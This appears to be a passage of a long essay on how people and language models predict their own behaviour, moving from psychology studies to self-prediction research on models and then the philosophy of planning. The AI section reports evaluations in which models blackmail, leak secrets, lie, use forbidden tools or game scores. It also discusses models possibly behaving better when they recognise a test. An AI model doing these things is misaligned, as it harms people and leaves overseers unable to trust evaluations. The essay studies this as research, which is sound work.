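| What she expects to get if the return is low | $1.00 | $0.88 |
| Average | $1.55 | $1.49 |
| What she gets by cashing in | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Her choice | Invest | Cash in |

The true average is $1.60 in both columns. In the second column she thinks there is a 12 per cent chance that she will take nothing when she could have a dollar, and this is enough to reverse her decision.

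The noisy-self model fitted significantly better than perfect foresight for 55 per cent of participants. It also fitted better than a model with a fixed chance of error for 38 per cent, and worse for only 2 per cent. The estimates imply that participants expected to choose correctly about three quarters of the time. The fit usually improved when Chakraborty and Kendall let later payments count for less than immediate ones, even though all the money arrived together. They call this cognitive discounting and attribute it to the effort of thinking forward through the problem. When the model includes cognitive discounting, about 90 per cent of participants are classified as forecasting their later choices imperfectly. Without it, 40 to 60 per cent are classified as rational, so the estimated share of people who make this mistake depends heavily on the model.

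Chakraborty and Kendall did not ask participants what they expected to do, but inferred it from their investments. A participant might instead have been put off by a low number on the screen, without forecasting anything. In one rival model, people blend the payments on offer without forecasting any choice. The noisy-self model did better than this rival for 37 per cent of participants and worse for 5 per cent, and the comparison was inconclusive for the other 58 per cent.

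A second group of 251 people faced a three-step version. They too invested less when the irrelevant final return was low, though the effect was weaker. At the middle step, however, participants chose wrongly about a fifth of the time, so some of their self-doubt was accurate. In the University of Miami's *Why people struggle to predict their own future decisions*, Kendall advises people to plan their future choices before thinking about what to do today. The experiment did not test this advice, but an investor who followed it would decide what to do with a low return before deciding how much to leave in.

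### Present intentions count for too much

Unlike the investors, who expected too little of themselves, people who mean to do something worthwhile usually expect too much. *On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) lists research in which people overestimated how much they would save and how likely they were to give blood, and expected to finish a task sooner than they did.

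Koehler and Poon proposed in 2006 that when people predict their own behaviour, they start from how strongly they now intend to do it, because this is easy to judge, and then adjust too little for everything else. In one of their experiments, people estimated how likely they were to take part in a later online survey for a student's project. Telling people that their help was crucial, rather than just useful, raised their intentions and predictions but had little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey barely changed the predictions but substantially increased participation.

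According to the National Cancer Institute, people's intentions predict their health behaviour well by the standards of the field but leave 70 to 80 per cent of the variation unexplained. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5. Studies of health screening and low-fat diets found that intentions predict behaviour better when they stay stable over time.

People who give too much weight to their intentions when predicting their own behaviour can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Suppose that 20 per cent of people with weak intentions follow through and 40 per cent of people with strong ones do, but that the first group puts its chances at 10 per cent and the second at 80 per cent. People in the second group will fail to follow through much more often than they expect. People in the first group are slightly too pessimistic, and some will give up plans they would have carried out.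 The optimistic error gets most of the attention because people mostly make plans they feel strongly about.

One possible remedy is to think about what might go wrong. Poon and colleagues tested this on shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for home or garden projects. The shoppers estimated their chance of finishing within 30 days, and some first considered possible obstacles and competing demands on their time. Of the 211 who made predictions, 130 later reported what had happened. A second study followed 266 adults who had named a household project or leisure activity they had not yet started but hoped to complete within three months.

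Thinking about obstacles first did not make the predictions more realistic. People had not played the obstacles down, since they rated them about as important beforehand as they did looking back. A statistical formula that gave the expected obstacles their best possible weight was no more accurate than people's own predictions. Poon and colleagues conclude that people know about the obstacles but fail to see how weakly their present intentions predict what they will do. These follow-ups relied on people's own reports. A third of the shoppers who had agreed to a second interview could not be reached or did not answer, although their first answers were much like everyone else's.

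If people imagine their future selves being as keen as they are now, a detailed simulation may be no more accurate than a vague one. Someone who pictures herself painting the living room, for example, may not predict her behaviour any better by also picturing the wait for the first coat to dry. Poon and colleagues describe an alternative, the "outside approach", in which people base a prediction on relevant past experience. Someone who has finished three of her last ten projects would start from a 30 per cent chance of finishing the next one, however keen she feels about it.

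### Kinder and braver in imagination

People are especially optimistic about behaviour they admire. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) investigated why people usually think they are more generous than their peers. They compared people's predictions about themselves and about their peers with what people did, to test whether people are too flattering about themselves or too cynical about others.

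| | Predicted for oneself | Predicted for peers | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a flower for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Donating from a $5 payment | $2.44 | $1.83 | $1.53 |

In all three cases, the prediction for other people was much closer to the truth. According to an article in The Psychologist, people seem to understand others' behaviour better than their own, and they also overestimate how likely they are to vote for President or take over an unpleasant lab experiment to spare a ten-year-old girl.

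The essay *Addressing decision theory's simulation problem* proposed that people predict themselves the same way they predict others. If so, they must at least use different information. A student thinking about her classmates probably considers how busy and forgetful students are, but when she thinks about herself, she considers how much she cares about the charity.

A person could predict her own behaviour more accurately by using her forecast for other people. But her prediction about herself is still informative, because people who say they will act are more likely to do so than those who say they won't. A later paper by Epley and Dunning, on voting and other behaviour, calls this combination "enhanced discrimination but exacerbated bias". A sensible forecaster would start from a lower figure for everyone, then adjust it for how much more or less enthusiastic she is than others.

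The gap between what people predict and what they do is even larger when they have to confront someone. In *Real versus imagined gender harassment* (2001), Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked three sexually harassing questions, such as whether people found them desirable. 62 per cent said they would challenge him, and 68 per cent said they would refuse to answer at least one question. Woodzicka and LaFrance then invited 50 other women to what they believed was a real interview, and the interviewer asked half of them the same questions. All 25 answered every question. Most of the women who imagined the interview expected to feel angry and hardly any expected to feel afraid, but in the real interview fear was more common than anger.

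Kerry Kawakami and colleagues (2009), in *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism*, studied 120 students who were not Black. Some sat in a room where a white man made a racist remark about a Black man who had just left. Others read about the scene or watched it on video and predicted how they would react. Each student then chose one of the two men as a partner for a task. Of those who had predicted their reactions, 17 per cent chose the white man, compared with 63 per cent of those who had been in the room. They also expected to be much more upset than the students in the room were.

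Jennifer Crosby and Johannes Wilson (2015) found a similar gap with a homophobic slur. In their study of 72 people, nearly half of those who imagined hearing the slur said they would object, but nobody who actually heard it objected. The exact percentages are uncertain because the samples are small, but the same pattern has now appeared with three different insults.

All three studies compare one group's forecasts with another group's conduct, so they measure average error and cannot be used to tell which individuals were wrong. The forecasters also had an easier task, because they knew that the insult was the point of the story, while the women in the interview had to work out what was happening as they tried to get a job. A planner who imagines a difficult moment has the same advantage, because she has already picked out the moment that matters.

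People sometimes expect to behave worse than they do. Rimma Teper, Michael Inzlicht and Elizabeth Page-Gould (2011) gave students a maths test that would reveal the answers if they pressed a key. Another group of students, who only predicted how they would act, expected to cheat more than the test-takers did. The test-takers showed stronger bodily signs of emotion, and Teper and colleagues think this emotion helped to restrain them. The forecasters could imagine the benefit of cheating but did not feel the unease of being about to cheat.

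### Predicting one state from another

George Ainslie's pigeons and the savers who spend their money change their preferences as a reward gets closer. People can also mispredict their behaviour because they are in a different physical or emotional state when they predict it than when they act. The economist George Loewenstein calls this a hot-cold empathy gap. In a "cold" state, such as being well fed or rested, people underestimate how hunger, pain, fear or craving will affect them. In a "hot" state, they have trouble imagining that the feeling will pass.

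Michael Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) tested the first half of this claim on roughly a hundred smokers. At one session, the smokers predicted how much money they would want in return for delaying a cigarette while craving one at a second session. Those who were not craving when they made the prediction later demanded more than they had expected to. Those who were already craving showed no such gap. A smoker who has just put out a cigarette imagines that waiting will be easy later, and so fails to predict that they will act differently.

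The other half of the claim fits a study by Gary Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues (2007), in which 13 people receiving buprenorphine, a treatment for heroin addiction, put a value on getting an extra dose five days later. They typically valued it at $60 when asked just before their regular dose, while they were craving it, and at $35 just after. Both figures were for the same future day, so at least one must be wrong, though the study doesn't show which. The study was very small, and the participants were valuing a drug, not predicting an action. But someone who plans her morning while exhausted could make the same mistake and rule out a run that she would have been willing to take.

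An empathy gap is an error in the forecast, whereas the agent with hyperbolic discounting can correctly predict that her preference will reverse and still act on the reversed preference. The remedies therefore differ, and someone with an empathy gap can improve her forecast by making it in the state she expects to be in later. For instance, she can decide how much food to buy for a hungry evening when she is already hungry.

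### Forecasts that change what they predict

Predicting one's own behaviour can also change it. In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980), the psychologist Steven Sherman describes an experiment in which callers asked some residents of an American town whether they would spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity if asked. About 48 per cent said they would. When another caller later actually asked them to collect, 31 per cent of those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4 per cent of people who had not.

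People's forecasts of whether they would volunteer were far too high when they made them, because hardly any of them would otherwise have volunteered. Making the forecast raised the share who volunteered by 27 percentage points and removed well over half of the error, which is why Sherman called such errors self-erasing. People who predicted that they would refuse to sing over the telephone, or to write an essay against their own views, also became more likely to refuse.

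When the same people predict and then act, as in the research on blood donation and household projects, making the prediction may already have improved their behaviour, which would make the measured error too small. In Sherman's data, people's predictions differed from their own later behaviour by 17 percentage points, but from the behaviour of people who made no prediction by 44. The studies of harassment and racism avoid this problem because the people who made the forecasts were not the people whose behaviour was measured.

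Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported in 1987 that students who predicted whether they would vote turned out at a rate about 25 percentage points higher than students who made no prediction. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich (2003) repeated the test on a much larger group of voters and found no reliable effect. Studies of the same effect in blood donors have had mixed results.

Chantelle Wood and colleagues (2016) combined 116 tests of whether asking people about their behaviour changes it, and estimated the average effect at 0.24 standard deviations. Angela Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) looked only at health behaviour, found an effect of 0.09 and saw signs that studies with no effect had gone unpublished. If 40 per cent of people would have done something anyway, asking them about it would raise this to about 51 per cent by the first estimate and about 44 per cent by the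 second. The effect on Sherman's volunteers looks unusually strong by comparison.

Most of this research concerns things people think they ought to do. But Gavan Fitzsimons, Joseph Nunes and Patti Williams (2007) found that asking students how often they expected to skip class led them to skip it more. A woman who predicts that she will stay in bed may therefore become slightly more likely to do so, and a prediction that would have been wrong could come true because she made it. However, participants in these experiments were answering someone else's question. A prediction that a planner makes privately, while choosing an alarm time, may have less influence.

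### When each kind of error occurs

Most of these results are missed departures, but the false alarms have something in common too.

| What people forecast | Usual error | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Turning down a poor return | False alarm | The right choice is obvious when it arrives but takes an extra step of thought beforehand |
| Resisting the chance to cheat | False alarm | The forecaster does not feel the unease that will hold her back |
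| Finishing a project or giving blood | Missed departure | A strong present intention stands in for the chance of acting |
| Giving, voting or cooperating | Missed departure | The forecaster thinks about her values more than the circumstances |
| Objecting to an insult | Missed departure | Fear, surprise and other demands are missing from the imagined scene |
| Waiting for a cigarette | Missed departure | The forecaster is not craving one |

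In both kinds of error, the imagined scene leaves out something that will affect the real choice. If it leaves out a temptation, a fear or a distraction, the simulated self follows the plan more easily than the real one will. The simulated self does worse than the real one when the scene omits something that helps, such as a plain choice between a dollar and nothing. A planner can therefore ask what will be different at the later moment, and whether it will make the plan easier or harder to follow.

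The number of rows in the table does not show how common each error is. Psychologists have mostly studied behaviour that people approve of but often fail to carry out, where missed departures are likely. Chakraborty and Kendall found so many false alarms partly because their participants reached the second step whether or not they had foreseen it correctly.

The Battleship and Hangman players do not fit in the table because they had no plan to keep or drop. But their habit of simulating a typical game would distort plans that run over many days. Suppose a woman gets up for her run on four mornings out of five, and each morning is independent of the others. If she imagines a typical morning, she sees herself getting up, so she may expect to manage all ten mornings of a training plan. Her chance of doing so is only about 11 per cent. If she instead gets up on only one morning in five and needs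 a single early start in the next ten days, she may imagine a typical morning, see herself asleep and give up on the idea, although she has an 89 per cent chance of getting up at least once.

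## How accurately language models predict their own behaviour

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A developer can preview how a model might behave by putting a copy of it in an invented scenario and recording what it does, whereas someone setting an alarm cannot watch in advance what she will do the next morning. The developer can also ask the model what it would do.

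A researcher who wants to know how often a model will abandon a correct answer when a user objects can stage a hundred such conversations. The same policy chooses the replies in the staged conversations and the real ones, so she is simulating the agent and her forecast doesn't rely on the model's predictions about itself, which could be faulty. The forecast can still be wrong if the staged conversations are unlike the real ones, or if she stages too few.

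When someone asks a language model how it would behave, it may answer by working through an imagined conversation, but it may also draw on what it has read about AI assistants or on training in how an assistant should describe itself.

### Predicting the next reply

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported an early positive result in *Looking Inward*. They asked models questions about how they would reply to hypothetical prompts. For example, they might ask for the third letter of the model's reply to a prompt requesting an animal's name. A model that would reply "elephant" should answer "e". They finetuned the models (trained them further) on examples of such questions, taking the correct answers from each model's actual replies.

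Binder and colleagues tested whether a model had learned more about itself than an outsider could. They trained model A to predict its own replies and trained model B on the same facts about A. A then predicted its own replies to new prompts more accurately than B did. They concluded that A has privileged access to its own behaviour, meaning a source of knowledge about itself that an outside observer lacks.

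*LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* suggests that a model asked to predict the third letter of its reply may be simulating itself, working out "elephant" internally and then reading off the third letter. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a sceptical reader proposed that the finetuned models had only learned to read the question as "What is the third letter of the answer to this prompt?" That may well be right, but a model that does this still forecasts its reply by working it out, which is a one-step simulation. The objection is a reason not to call the result introspection, but it doesn't make the forecast less accurate.

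A more serious problem is that A and B differ in many ways. Suppose A tends to name large animals and B small ones. Training B on A's replies will make it better at predicting A, but on an unfamiliar prompt B may still predict according to its own tendencies. A has an advantage here because its own tendencies are the ones being predicted. A model very similar to A would have almost the same advantage, even without any access to A's internal workings.

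*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) controlled for this by comparing 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers that training started from. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to two slightly different sentences, and also asked it which was better English. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. The researchers found no such advantage. A model's answers agreed only weakly even with its own probabilities, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These models were not specially trained to predict themselves, so the result does not contradict Binder and colleagues, but it makes their comparison less convincing.

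How narrow the skill is matters more for planning than what we call it. Binder and colleagues had no success getting models to predict their own long replies, and their models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They also point out that anyone who has the prompt could run the model on it instead of asking it for a prediction.

### Predicting habits across situations

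A planner usually wants to know how an agent tends to behave in a certain kind of situation. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine behavioural evaluations to test how well language models predict this about themselves. They tested six smaller models and three larger ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), and ran each larger model with and without extra reasoning.

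The evaluations covered:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- accuracy on exam questions
- giving up correct answers under pushback
- choosing wrong answers that earn more points
- using forbidden tools under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for a customer
- handing that customer over to a human
- "agentic misalignment", in which a model whose goals are under threat can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die.

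Each evaluation has several conditions. In the pushback test, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict how many times "out of 100 situations like this" it would change its answer. They scored the predictions by correlation, which is 1 when predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the measured rates and 0 when they show no such relation. Correlation does not depend on the overall level, so a model that predicts 10, 20 and 30 per cent where the true rates are 60, 70 and 80 scores 1. A model that gives the same prediction for every condition scores 0.

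| What the predictor had to go on | Whom the question was about | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | Capable AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model itself | +0.19 |
| The same rates, read by a different model | The model under test | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model itself | +0.24 |
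| The exact test items | Capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each answering about itself | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody was asked | +0.53 |

Direct self-reports predict the models' behaviour very poorly here. Showing the models the exact test items helps, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. A question about AI agents in general predicts about as well, so the improvement seems to come from reading the items rather than from self-knowledge. Either question could still have a small advantage.

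Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's item-based predictions with every model's behaviour. The predictions scored +0.27 against the behaviour of the model that made them and +0.25 against that of the other models. Models were also no better at interpreting their own past record than another model's.

These comparisons would mean little if all models behaved alike, because a model would then have nothing distinctive to know about itself. Models are close to alike in exam accuracy, since they find the same subjects hard. But other models' behaviour did not help predict when a model would break the airline's rules (−0.09). Self-knowledge could have improved those predictions considerably, yet direct self-report scored +0.01 and predictions from the items scored +0.11. These scores may be low partly because the conversations were long and the model saw only how each one began.

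There is some sign that self-predictions contain information specific to the model. Blandfort and Pawar found that, across all nine evaluations, item-based self-predictions still correlated with behaviour (+0.12) after accounting for what other models' behaviour predicted. They note that this correlation could also arise if the model read the items in a way the other models did not.

### A bias in the model's favour

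Models mostly rate themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact items, the gap was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main findings.

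Direct self-reports were 19 points too low on average compared with what the models did, and 42 points too low for using forbidden tools. Many of these errors were departures from intended behaviour that the models did not predict. Asking about AI agents in general does not always give a more accurate answer. For choosing wrong answers that earn a higher score, self-reports were only 2 points too low on average, while answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

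The wording of a question seems to change what kind of answer a model gives. A model often states a policy, such as "I would not", when asked what it would do, but estimates a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. When Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the question, the share of answers that were exactly zero fell from 72 to 49 per cent. This resembles the difference between intention and expectation in people.

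Language models can predict their own misconduct less accurately when it is described in more detail. One Gemini model predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring option 75 per cent of the time on average. When the description made clear that this meant giving a wrong answer for points, its prediction fell to zero.

### Running the model instead of asking it

Blandfort and Pawar also ran the models on scenarios written by GPT-5.5. It wrote 25 for each condition from a short description, with up to five user messages in each. The model under test went through every scenario twice, and a grader recorded whether it took the action in question. In another version, GPT-5.5 also saw ten of the real test items and could reuse or adapt them.

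| Method | All nine evaluations | Agentic misalignment only |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about itself, from a description | +0.04 | +0.19 |
| Asking the model about itself, with the exact items | +0.24 | +0.18 |
| Running it in scenarios written from a description | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| Running it in scenarios written with real items in view | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| Using other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.30 |

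When only a description was available, running the model did better than asking it directly, but worse than asking it which of two described situations would make it more likely to act (+0.22). When the exact items were available, asking did better than running. Running also takes the most work, since it requires 50 graded conversations per condition, while a question takes a few words.

The overall result was weak, even though the simulated agent was the real one, because the scenarios differed from the real ones. They tended to bring out less of the behaviour, so the resulting forecasts were 11 points too low on average.

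The agentic misalignment evaluation was the main exception. Running the models on newly written prompts predicted their behaviour much better than asking them in any form, but only when the writer of those prompts had not seen the originals. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a writer with only a description presented the key decision directly, while a writer with the originals copied their format, an inbox of emails, and usually failed to recreate the pressure. Models behaved well in almost every copied version of the scenario in which a person could die, though they misbehaved in up to 85 per cent of runs in the original. The explanation is plausible, but Blandfort and Pawar proposed it after seeing the results, and it concerns only one of nine evaluations.

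Blandfort and Pawar fixed the method's settings using the other evaluations, so its success there does not come from tuning them to the test. That success was measured on seven model versions, because the other five never misbehaved and there was no misbehaviour to predict.

### Teaching a model to predict itself

Training can make a model better at predicting its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on records of their own behaviour and asked them to predict how strongly the wording of a question would affect their answers. They measured this effect by how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". The table gives correlations for kinds of question left out of the training.

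| Model | Before training, with its own behaviour | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves, but the training also changed their behaviour. The records they were trained on therefore became out of date, as they do for the card player that retrains on its own games. Qwen's predictions ended up closer to its old behaviour than to its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama partly describes the model it used to be. On these figures, that description fits Qwen better, because Llama's predictions matched its new behaviour more closely, even though Llama's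 behaviour had changed the most. A developer has to measure behaviour again after the training to know how accurate the predictions are.

None of the training produced a broad improvement across the evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar trained some models on questions about a single reply, the kind of training Binder and colleagues had used. Llama's accuracy on those questions rose from 46 to 74 per cent, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from +0.18 to +0.19.

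They suggest that this is because the computation that produces a reply already contains the information about that reply, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. No single computation contains a rate across many situations. They have not tested this idea, but it would explain why a model can predict what it is about to write without being able to predict how often it gives in to users.

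### The dispute over privileged access

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with the example of hunger, since you know that you are hungry without watching yourself eat. Researchers disagree about whether language models have anything like this. Part of the disagreement is about how strict a test should be.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed an undemanding definition of introspection, under which a model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately and that state helped cause the description. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A model would meet the definition if it wrote a sentence, judged it to be rather wild, and correctly concluded that its temperature was high.

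Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a patient who reads her own thermometer would also count as introspecting. They require that the model's method be more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In their tests, four models nearly always reported a high sampling temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance. The stricter definition seems more useful for forecasting, since asking a model adds little if anyone could infer the answer from its output.

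The strongest evidence for privileged access comes from experiments that alter a model's internal state directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the pattern of activity for a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added that pattern to the model's activity while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. They did so before the concept had affected their output, so they could not have inferred it from their own words. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable.

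Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this design tests privileged access but doubt that it shows a model monitoring its own states, because the model might only notice that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and its internal activity was not altered directly. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too. They did not have access to Lindsey's models, so the result may not hold for Claude. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, similarly argue that models detect that something has happened but cannot tell which concept was injected.

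Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers have computed from its internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input text did at least as well as the model, so a model could succeed on these tests without looking inward. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) describes privileged access as still debated, and its results do not settle the matter for models without special training.

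Most of these experiments have little to do with predicting behaviour. A model that detects an injected concept is reporting its present state, and may be unable to predict whether it will later lie under pressure. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts such as which of their internal components handled a particular word. Researchers can check these reports exactly, but a model could get every one right and still mispredict its own choices.

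Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to planning. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and then asked whether the word was intended. The model normally answered that it was an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it answered that the word was intended. This suggests that the answer drew on some record of what the model had been about to say, which is a form of access to its own intentions. But the experiment only tested this for a single word already in the reply, and a forecast has to cover future situations.

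A good forecast of a model's behaviour does not require privileged access to the model. The best predictor that Blandfort and Pawar tried was the average behaviour of other models. People's forecasts of their peers were also often more accurate than their forecasts of themselves. A developer who cannot measure a model directly would do better to look at how similar models behave than to ask the model to predict its own behaviour.

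### Why a described scene can differ from a real one

A description of a situation leaves out details that can affect what a model does. For example, a short account of a threat to the model's goals may omit the message that would have led it to blackmail someone. In a long task, the model's early actions also change what it faces later, and a question that describes only the start of the task does not include those changes.

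A model may also recognise that the scenario is invented. Like the simulated Dave who noticed the polygons, it then knows something it would not know in the real situation. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast will be too favourable. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did nothing wrong in any of the 24 conditions of the agentic misalignment evaluation. They may be safer than the other models, or they may have recognised that it was a test. Blandfort and Pawar say their controls cannot detect whether a model has recognised the test.

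If a model recognises some staged scenarios as tests, the results could rank its risks in the wrong order. Suppose that in real use a model would blackmail someone in 40 per cent of cases of one kind and leak secrets in 20 per cent of cases of another. If it recognises three quarters of the staged blackmail scenarios and never blackmails anyone in those, its blackmail rate in testing is 10 per cent. If it recognises none of the staged leak scenarios, its leak rate in testing is still 20 per cent, so leaking looks like the greater risk. Running more scenarios of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

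The measured behaviour in these comparisons also came from staged tests. The +0.56 for agentic misalignment shows how well one set of invented scenarios predicted what models do in another. If models treat both sets as tests, the results can agree closely and still differ from what models do when the emails are real.

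## What to do when the simulation shows the plan being dropped

Suppose a woman is invited to a party tonight. She would like to go, have one glass of wine and leave, but when she imagines herself there, she sees herself drinking heavily. Assume the simulation is accurate. The table shows how much she values each way the evening could go, both this afternoon and once she is at the party.

| | Value this afternoon | Value at the party |
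|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 2 |
| Go and have one glass | 10 | 5 |
| Go and drink heavily | 0 | 8 |

She has to choose whether to go and then, if she goes, how much to drink.

A naive chooser ignores the forecast and picks the plan she likes best this afternoon, which is to go to the party and have one glass. Once there, she values heavy drinking at 8 and one glass at 5, so she drinks heavily and has an evening worth 0 by this afternoon's standards. A sophisticated chooser starts from the last choice and works backwards. She sees that she will drink heavily if she goes, so she rules out the plan of having one glass. That leaves heavy drinking, worth 0, and staying at home, worth 4, so she stays at home. A resolute chooser goes, has one glass because that was her plan, and gets the evening worth 10.

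*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) describes two ways to deal with a foreseeable change of preference. A person can bind himself in advance or, if he can't, choose the best of the plans he will actually follow. The second approach is called sophisticated choice. In the 1970s the economist Peter Hammond extended this reasoning from saving and spending to choices of any kind. In his best-known example, a person would most like to try an addictive drug and then stop. A sophisticated chooser never tries it, because he knows he won't stop once he starts.

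All three methods agree when an agent will carry out its best plan. Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, study ideal agents who never choose badly. One of these agents can take 40 or toss a coin. Heads gives 100, and tails gives a choice between 0 and 100. The agent will certainly take the 100, so tossing the coin is worth 100 to it, whichever method it uses.

Naive choice is hard to defend in someone who has the forecast, since she ignores evidence about what will happen. The main complaint about sophisticated choice is that it is wasteful. The woman gives up an evening worth 10 for one worth 4, although only her own later decision stands in her way. Even by the standards she will have at the party, one glass (5) is better than staying at home (2). The philosopher Edward McClennen defends resolute choice because both the earlier and the later self do better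 with it than with sophisticated choice.

But once she is at the party, she can no longer choose to have stayed at home. Her options are worth 5 and 8, and it is unclear why an old plan should make her take the 5. McClennen looks for a fair bargain between a person's selves at different times. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that the earlier self will not be there to respond if the later one breaks the bargain. In practice, if the simulation is accurate, the woman is also not a resolute chooser, since it would otherwise have shown her keeping to one glass as planned, and wishing to be one will not change what she does tonight.

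### Professor Procrastinate

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a moral version of the problem in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a new book, and the best thing he can do is accept the invitation and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, though he could, and that would be the worst result. If he declines, a less expert reviewer will write one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives another example, a guest who could be pleasant at an ex-partner's wedding but would freely choose to get drunk and ruin it.

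Actualists say the professor should decline, because what he would actually do after accepting bears on what he should do now. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. Cohen and Timmerman's *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism* traces the dispute to an argument that utilitarianism is incoherent. In the professor's case, such an argument might be that a utilitarian seems to have to say both that he ought to accept, as part of the best course, and that he ought not to, since accepting will lead to the worst one.

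A problem with possibilism is that if the professor follows its advice to accept and then, as predicted, doesn't write the review, nobody reviews the book. Possibilists can reply that he was also supposed to write the review, and that if he isn't going to write it, he should at least decline. But when he has to answer the invitation, he needs the advice about what to do if he won't write the review, and that advice agrees with actualism.

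Timmerman and Cohen raise the main objection to actualism, which is that it lets people avoid obligations. Suppose spite towards the book's author would keep the professor from writing the review. Under actualism, he should still decline, so his spite frees him from a duty that a kinder reviewer would have.

Several views lie between the two. Douglas Portmore defends securitism, on which what the professor ought to do depends on what he can ensure through the intentions and attitudes he has now. If a firm intention today would get the review written, he should accept, even if he would not in fact form that intention. If no intention he could form today would be enough, he should decline. This rules out some excuses, but a person whose bad habits would defeat any present intention still has no duty to accept. Timmerman and Cohen defend hybridism, on which "ought" has two senses, and the professor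 ought to accept in one sense and decline in the other. That fits both intuitions, but he can send only one reply, so he still needs to know which sense to act on.

*Probabilism* is another option for people who think free choice requires an open future. On this view, there may be no fact yet about what the professor would do, only a probability. *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, by the philosopher Stephen White, discusses a related approach of Jackson's, in which a person takes the action with the highest expected value, given how likely she is to do various things later. As in the earlier example of starting a project, the professor should accept only if he is likely enough to finish. A sophisticated chooser with an uncertain forecast would follow the same rule.

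### The charge of evading responsibility

White imagines a man who has just come into a lot of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees it would be better to save it, but insists that he is only making a prediction, and that anyone who knows him would make the same one. His answer is disturbing even if he is right, because he is predicting something he ought to be deciding.

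Berislav Marušić, whose marathon runner example came up earlier, calls this "epistemic evasion". He thinks that when it is up to someone whether she does something, she should settle the question by weighing the reasons for and against it. If she looks at her record instead, she treats the matter as though it were not up to her.

Marušić also argues from the idea that it is irrational to intend something while believing one probably won't do it. If the professor may intend to write the review only when he is likely to write it, his reasons for writing it seem to count only so far as they make him likely to do so. But the book is just as important however lazy he is. Marušić concludes that people can rationally resolve to do difficult things, and believe they will succeed, even when the evidence points to failure. They should treat their past failures as a sign of how difficult the task is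 and plan accordingly.

White replies with the example of someone who would like to telephone her mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel if she does. Without denying that she would be responsible for what she said, this person recognises that deciding beforehand to be kind won't ensure that she is, because she will probably abandon the decision. White thinks sending an email instead is a sensible way to manage this fault.

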